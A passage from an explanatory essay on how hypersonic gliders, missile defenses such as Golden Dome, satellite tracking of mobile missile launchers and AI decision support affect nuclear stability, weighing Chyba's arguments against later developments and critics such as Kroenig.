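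Because of these limits, a glider could not threaten half a continent until the last minute. Wilkening's problem remains, however, because an area the size of Pennsylvania can easily contain both an air base and a nuclear missile brigade. Ballistic missiles can create the same problem if they carry warheads that use fins or flaps to maneuver during reentry, since these could also shift their aim by hundreds of kilometers. A ban on gliders alone would still allow such warheads.

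Wilkening's scenario also requires that China be able to launch on warning, and that its leaders think waiting would be worse than starting a nuclear war over an attack that might be conventional. The first condition looks more plausible than it did in 2020, because China now appears to have warning satellites. The second depends on how leaders would think under extreme pressure, which calculations of flight paths cannot determine.

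### Deployment, war and the prospects for limits

Gliders are easier to limit than most of the technologies in Chyba's essay. They have little civilian use, they need flight tests that rivals can observe, and they develop slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. Chyba therefore thinks formal limits on some classes of hypersonic vehicle are technically possible, but he sees political obstacles. The major powers want conventional versions, a treaty would probably have to include more than two countries, and arms control between the United States and Russia was already collapsing in 2020. Two US Air Force scholars whom Chyba cites, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, thought a multilateral agreement so unlikely that they proposed an automated nuclear response instead. The New START treaty expired in February 2026, leaving even less existing arms control on which to base a new agreement.

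Countries have meanwhile begun deploying gliders. Russia put its nuclear-armed Avangard glider into service on long-range missiles at the end of 2019. China declared its DF-17 missile, which carries a shorter-range glider, operational in October 2019. The United States gave up on intercontinental gliders after trouble with the HTV-2 and turned to non-nuclear ones with ranges of up to about 3,000 kilometers. The Air Force decided in 2023 not to buy its version after several failed tests, while the Army and Navy continued with a shared design.

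This shift makes Pollack's concern about speed less pressing and Wilkening's more so. An American glider with a range of 3,000 kilometers is a weapon for a regional war, where many of its likely targets would be near Chinese nuclear forces. Wright and Tracy calculate that over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers, a glider that slows to Mach 5 before its dive takes about 30 percent longer to reach its target than a ballistic missile with a maneuvering warhead.

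The war in Ukraine provides limited evidence about hypersonic gliders. Russia's Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft and steered by fins near the end of its flight, and its Tsirkon is a cruise missile powered by an engine. Neither glides long distances. In May 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had shot down a Kinzhal with an American Patriot interceptor. That fits Wright and Tracy's argument that a weapon's speed near the target, after the air has slowed it, matters more for defense than its advertised top speed. They estimate that the best Patriot interceptors can defend a small area against gliders that begin their dive below about Mach 10. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the attacks provide no evidence about whether a nuclear-armed country would misread one.

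### Why a defense can look like part of an attack

With missile defense, unlike cyber weapons, rivals know roughly what the other side has. They worry about what it is for.

Chyba writes that a credible missile defense might persuade an attacker that an attack would fail, assure the defender's leaders that they need not rush to retaliate, or keep the damage low enough that a nuclear reply would seem disproportionate. Such a defense could work against North Korea, which has few long-range missiles. China worries that the same interceptors could stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

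An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival has 40 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting. If the country fires first, at least 60 missiles will get through, so the defense is nearly useless. If the rival instead strikes first and destroys 90 of the missiles, it can aim four interceptors at each of the remaining ten. Each missile then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through, and the defense has about a 52 percent chance of stopping all ten.

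No sane leader would risk their country on even odds, and the attacker's real odds would be worse, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. But the country with 100 missiles has to plan for the possibility that the defense works better than it expects. One remedy is to launch on warning, before the 90 missiles are lost, but this harms crisis stability. Another is to build more missiles, which restores deterrence but leads to an arms race. With 300 missiles, a first strike that again destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 30, and on average 12 or 13 of those would get past the 40 interceptors, compared with fewer than one before.

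In this example, North Korea has only ten missiles to begin with, so the defense has the same chance of stopping them without any first strike. This is why the United States can build a defense with only North Korea in mind and still alarm China.

The United States has made that purpose harder to believe. Chyba points to the 2019 Missile Defense Review, in which the Pentagon wrote that American missile defense "policy, strategy, and capabilities" must also address advanced Russian and Chinese missiles. He thinks this probably strengthened Russian and Chinese suspicions that the United States could repurpose its missile defenses. Those suspicions had some basis, although the Pentagon also wrote that the United States would still rely on nuclear deterrence against large Russian and Chinese attacks.

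### Golden Dome

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 went much further, calling for a defense of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their rockets are still burning. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish in about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbital interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea.

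China's foreign ministry said it was seriously concerned and urged Washington to abandon the project. In a joint statement, China and Russia called the project deeply destabilizing.

Supporters answer that both countries have built new missiles and defenses while the United States held back. They also argue that a country with no defense invites blackmail, since a rival could threaten a small strike and gamble that Washington would not risk total war in reply. This second argument is a version of Chyba's point that a defense can deter by making an attack look futile. But a defense able to stop ten missiles in a small strike can also stop ten Chinese missiles that survive an American first strike. Even if American leaders intend only to stop small strikes, Chinese planners cannot be sure of that. Chyba concedes that accepting limits would mean giving up some hope of limiting damage from an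 attack, which is hard to explain to Congress and the public.

Chyba set aside the existing American missile defense because it was not new, but he warned that a large expansion, or even an announced change of doctrine, could have serious consequences. The January 2025 order is such a change of doctrine, and the plan would add many interceptors if Congress keeps funding it. The orbital interceptors count as new by his definition because no country has openly deployed such weapons on a significant scale, so all eleven of his questions apply to them.

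The American interceptors that now protect the whole country work only in space, above about 100 kilometers, and gliders fly below that altitude. Avangard, a Russian glider, therefore gives Russia some assurance that it could still retaliate, which is arguably stabilizing. Orbital interceptors that worked would threaten that assurance because they would attack the rocket before the glider separated. Russia and China would then have reason to build more missiles than the interceptors could handle, or to prepare to shoot down the interceptors.

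## How the technologies combine with artificial intelligence

A defense like Golden Dome would be most useful against a country that had already lost most of its missiles. In Chyba's last worked case, a country might lose them because an attacker could combine artificial intelligence with constant satellite surveillance to find the missiles built to survive a first strike.

A warhead of several hundred kilotons that is accurate enough to land within 100 meters of a silo will destroy it, however much concrete surrounds it, so Chyba thinks a first strike could plausibly eliminate most missiles in silos. Russia and China have put some of their missiles on trucks instead. A truck has little protection against a nuclear blast and survives only if the attacker does not know where it is.

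Enough satellites could remove the protection that mobile missile launchers get from moving. The satellites would have to watch an entire road network almost continuously, in all weather. They would send back far more data than human analysts could examine. AI would pick out the launchers in near real time, and hypersonic weapons would strike before the launchers moved. Chyba wrote in 2020 that no existing constellation could do this or was meant to, but that the idea "may not be incredible on a twenty-year timescale". It would become credible first against North Korea, an easier case than Russia or China.

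Some of the likely responses would add to the danger. Decoy launchers would be stabilizing because they would make a first strike harder, but they would also make it harder to count missiles for arms control. Jamming, blinding or hacking the satellites could look like the start of a nuclear attack, even if it was meant only to protect the launchers. A government that thought its mobile launchers were as exposed as its silos might also adopt launch on warning for them.

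Chyba argues that countries that felt targeted would probably see even an "objectively imperfect and vulnerable" tracking system as destabilizing. Announcing some other purpose for the satellites might not reassure Russia and China, which could assume that the announcement was false or that a later government would change its mind. Because his claim is about fear, technical flaws in the system do not refute it, but he does not estimate how strong the fear would be.

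### From 2,100 satellites to 17,000

In August 2019, about 2,100 active satellites were orbiting Earth. SpaceX had launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink internet network that May and planned to have more than 2,000 in orbit by the mid-2020s. On November 26, 2026, the total was 17,316, including 11,177 Starlink satellites, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026). Chyba mentioned Starlink satellites, which do not watch the ground, only to show what numbers were possible. Without them, the total was 6,139, about three times the 2019 figure.

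The United States has since announced a program much closer to Chyba's scenario. On July 31, 2026, the Space Force activated a squadron to track moving targets from orbit. According to *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026), the squadron will use hundreds of satellites for "continuous, real-time surveillance" of threats on the ground, in the air and at sea, anywhere in the world.

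Most of this is still to come. Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to 'enable' GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025) reported that the Space Force does not expect to launch the first satellites dedicated to tracking ground targets before 2028. Satellites built for other missions can help until then, and some already in orbit have "a low-end radar capability". Officials expect the first full regional squadron to serve the Indo-Pacific command, which would fight a war with China. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* describes a $4.16 billion contract with SpaceX for tracking aircraft.

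Trucks may be easier to follow than aircraft, though harder than ships. Dan Stewart made this comparison on a panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Moving Target Indications from Space*, explaining that ground vehicles are fairly slow and generally follow roads. But a missile crew can also park, hide or disguise its truck.

Ayre does not list nuclear missile launchers among the targets. By Chyba's reasoning, that omission would do little to reassure Beijing, because a system that can follow military trucks anywhere in the world might also be able to follow the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

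### Finding a launcher and hitting it

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that because of darkness and cloud, cameras in orbit can see the ground for only about 30 percent of all hours over land, so cameras alone are not enough. Radar works at night and through cloud. It detects a moving truck by the slight change in frequency that the truck's motion causes in the echo, but the satellite's own speed causes a change many times larger.

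In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missile launchers. The system could have taken detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

Companies now build small radar satellites for far less than large ones cost. The Finnish firm ICEYE spends $5 million to $10 million on each, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large satellite. Surveying the same area would therefore take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Their main advantage is that a hundred satellites can watch many places at once. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage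 of the Earth's surface, and the Space Force is planning for hundreds.

AI would still have to tell missile launchers from other trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet highways. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but developers need examples to train it on. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may keep some of its disguises and jammers out of peacetime exercises. An attacker might then discover during a first strike that nobody had trained the software on the ones the enemy was using.

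The launchers would also keep moving during the 20 to 40 minutes that an attacker's long-range ballistic missiles were in flight. At 60 kilometers per hour, a truck covers 20 kilometers in 20 minutes. It could then be anywhere along a 40-kilometer stretch if it has to stay on one road, or anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometers if it can go in any direction. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying it would take between several and a dozen nuclear warheads in the first case, and at least several dozen in the second. China may have about 28 launchers for its DF-41 missile, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Attacking all of them would take 336 warheads at 12 per launcher, or about 1,000 at 36 per launcher, and the DF-41 is only one of China's types of mobile missile.

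An attacker would need fewer warheads if it could send them a mobile launcher's new position during the flight. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might block them or even divert a warhead. Ordinary ballistic warheads could not use the updates because they cannot maneuver once the missile has released them. A glider can change course, which is probably more useful against mobile launchers than its speed, but it would still need a data link that the enemy could not disrupt.

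The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* rates the tracking more highly, arguing that a missile crew must now hide from radar and cameras at the same time. That is a serious problem for a launcher under a camouflage net, but much less of one for a launcher that looks like other trucks on the road.

Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable country could counter the tracking, but they are unsure whether it would feel safe without also building more nuclear weapons. They also describe a danger that does not require continuous tracking. Mobile launchers spend much of peacetime at their bases, and satellites might show the crews preparing to leave. An attacker that believed war was imminent might strike before the launchers scattered.

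### How Russia and China have responded

Stein (2026) reports in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Russian military thinkers already treat Starlink and Planet's imaging satellites as legitimate targets. Commercial radar satellites especially alarm them, because radar works through cloud and undermines Russia's traditional reliance on camouflage. This concern is mostly about battlefield intelligence, so it is only indirect evidence about mobile nuclear missiles.

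Stein also reports that, partly in response to Golden Dome, Russia is developing nuclear-armed satellites that could destroy many other satellites in low orbit. Moscow reveals little about these plans, but Stein believes that Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. If so, American leaders would have good reason to interpret an attack on their tracking satellites as Chyba feared, even if Russia only wanted to hide its launchers.

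Chyba and Legvold estimated China's arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2020, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) lists about 620. Fear of satellite tracking may have contributed to this growth, but America's missile defenses and accurate warheads gave China other reasons to build more weapons, so the growth is weak evidence for this part of Chyba's argument.

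### The "dangerous brew"

Chyba uses the phrase "a dangerous brew" for the combination of surveillance that seems to threaten mobile missiles, hypersonic weapons that could hit them quickly, and the cyber and anti-satellite weapons that each side would use against the other's surveillance and command systems. In a conventional war, both sides would use many of these technologies for reasons unrelated to a first strike, and each could misread the other's intentions.

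AI makes this worse by leaving less time to think. If one side's systems can find targets and choose responses within seconds, the other side has to match that pace or fight at a disadvantage. Commanders might have to make more and more decisions at what Chyba calls "machine speed".

Keeping a person in charge may not solve the problem, because people tend to trust a machine's advice over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias. An officer who receives an AI system's conclusion has no time to check the mass of data behind it and may feel forced to accept it. The officer would still formally make the decision but would do little to protect against the system's mistakes.

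Chyba also thinks the mixture seems "almost designed" to produce normal accidents, because its parts would interact in complex ways and too fast for people to intervene. Suppose jamming corrupts one side's satellite data, its software reports that enemy launchers are dispersing, and its commanders put their forces on alert. The other side's satellites detect the alert, and its software reports preparations for an attack. Each system may have worked roughly as intended. The usual safeguards may not help and can even make such accidents worse. Chyba infers this from a general theory of such accidents, since no two nuclear powers have fought a war with such systems on both sides.

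AI is also changing cyber threats. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was not a nuclear system and had no active defenders. The models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra starting access.

### Should a machine order the response?

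In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, the Air Force scholars who doubted that limits on hypersonic weapons could be negotiated, proposed using AI to respond to such weapons in time. They argued that Russian gliders and stealthy weapons, such as a planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, could leave American leaders too little time to respond, and that Russia might then doubt the threat of retaliation. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. They compared it to the Soviet Union's reported "dead hand", a system for retaliating after an attack.

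The worry about time has some basis. Fetter and Sankaran compare a Russian glider with an ordinary warhead, both aimed at the American missile silos near Minot, North Dakota. Radar would detect the glider nine minutes later than the warhead, and the glider would arrive three minutes sooner. To save the missiles in the silos, the president would have to order a launch at least nine minutes before impact. The president would have two minutes to decide after radar confirmed the glider attack, compared with 14 for the ordinary warhead.

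But early-warning satellites would still detect the launch, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States could confirm it with a second set of infrared satellites instead of radar. Russia would also need hundreds of gliders to threaten all 400 silos. American submarines would survive in any case, though someone would still need a way to send them an order. Lowther and McGiffin's concern about command and control is therefore more persuasive than a concern about the silos alone.

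Chyba accepts that the proposal to automate nuclear launch decisions is meant to protect stability, but he objects that it would put weapons "that could end human civilization" under the control of an AI. The system would also be likely to cause normal accidents as it interacted with Russia's new weapons, and it would remove the time in which a person might recognize a false alarm. Chyba and Legvold recommend making warning, command and communication systems more resilient, which would address much of the fear behind the proposal without automating the decision.

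They also recommend allowing AI to help interpret intelligence but not to "enter or creep into actual decision-making for nuclear weapons use". In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States similarly committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to the 2022 or 2024 statements, and none of them provides a way to check compliance.

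These promises rule out the 2019 proposal but still allow AI to give advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. A country could follow that rule and still suffer from automation bias, so the word "creep" in Chyba and Legvold's recommendation is important.

### Limits, talks and the end of New START

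One remedy Chyba proposes is that states not build satellite constellations so large and capable that mobile missiles become vulnerable. Other countries can easily verify the number of satellites and their orbits, and a limit would also reduce space debris. But a limit on total numbers would now have to accommodate more than 11,000 Starlink satellites, which pose little threat to missile launchers, even though a few hundred radar satellites might pose a serious one. Negotiators would probably have to limit types of sensor instead, which are harder to verify. They would also have to avoid restricting the large constellations that could make missile warning and communications more resilient.

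As with missile defense, limits would require the United States to give up some of its ability to limit damage from an attack, in this case the hope of destroying enemy missiles before launch. For technologies on which nobody can verify limits, including AI, Chyba recommends talks among potential adversaries to identify how a conflict might turn nuclear and what could prevent it. Chyba and Legvold suggest that the United States, Russia and China also pursue political agreements on destabilizing technologies, which would be easier to reach than treaties but easier to abandon.

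New START expired in February 2026, which makes these remedies harder to achieve. Chyba and Legvold had urged Washington and Moscow to extend the treaty from 2021 to 2026 and use the time to negotiate a successor. The two governments extended it but never agreed on a successor. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If the United States had used about 1,000 of them against China's DF-41 launchers, it would have had few left for anything else. Without the limit, it can deploy more warheads, so Chinese planners have more reason to take such an attack seriously.

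Linton Brooks, a former American arms control negotiator, warned in the *Dædalus* issue that some of the information the treaty provided "cannot be obtained in any other way". Better satellites can replace part of it by making it easier to count launchers and monitor compliance with agreements. But the satellites that would help verify a new treaty could also help an attacker find mobile missiles, which complicates Chyba's proposal.

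Political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees that these technologies are dangerous whoever has them. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he argues that their effect depends on which states gain the advantage. New capabilities could encourage Russia and China to attack their neighbors, he argues, because both want to change the international order, but would strengthen stability in the hands of the United States and its allies, which want to preserve it. By this reasoning, the ability to track Chinese launchers could help by making Beijing less willing to risk a war over Taiwan.

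Chyba acknowledges that some supporters of a new technology may deliberately put advantage ahead of near-term stability. Kroenig's argument is strongest if the main danger is deliberate aggression. It answers Chyba's concern about mistakes less well, because Chinese leaders who wrongly believe that gliders are heading for their nuclear forces will not be reassured by American support for the existing order. Kroenig's best reply is that American superiority would reduce the chance of the conventional war in which they might make that mistake.
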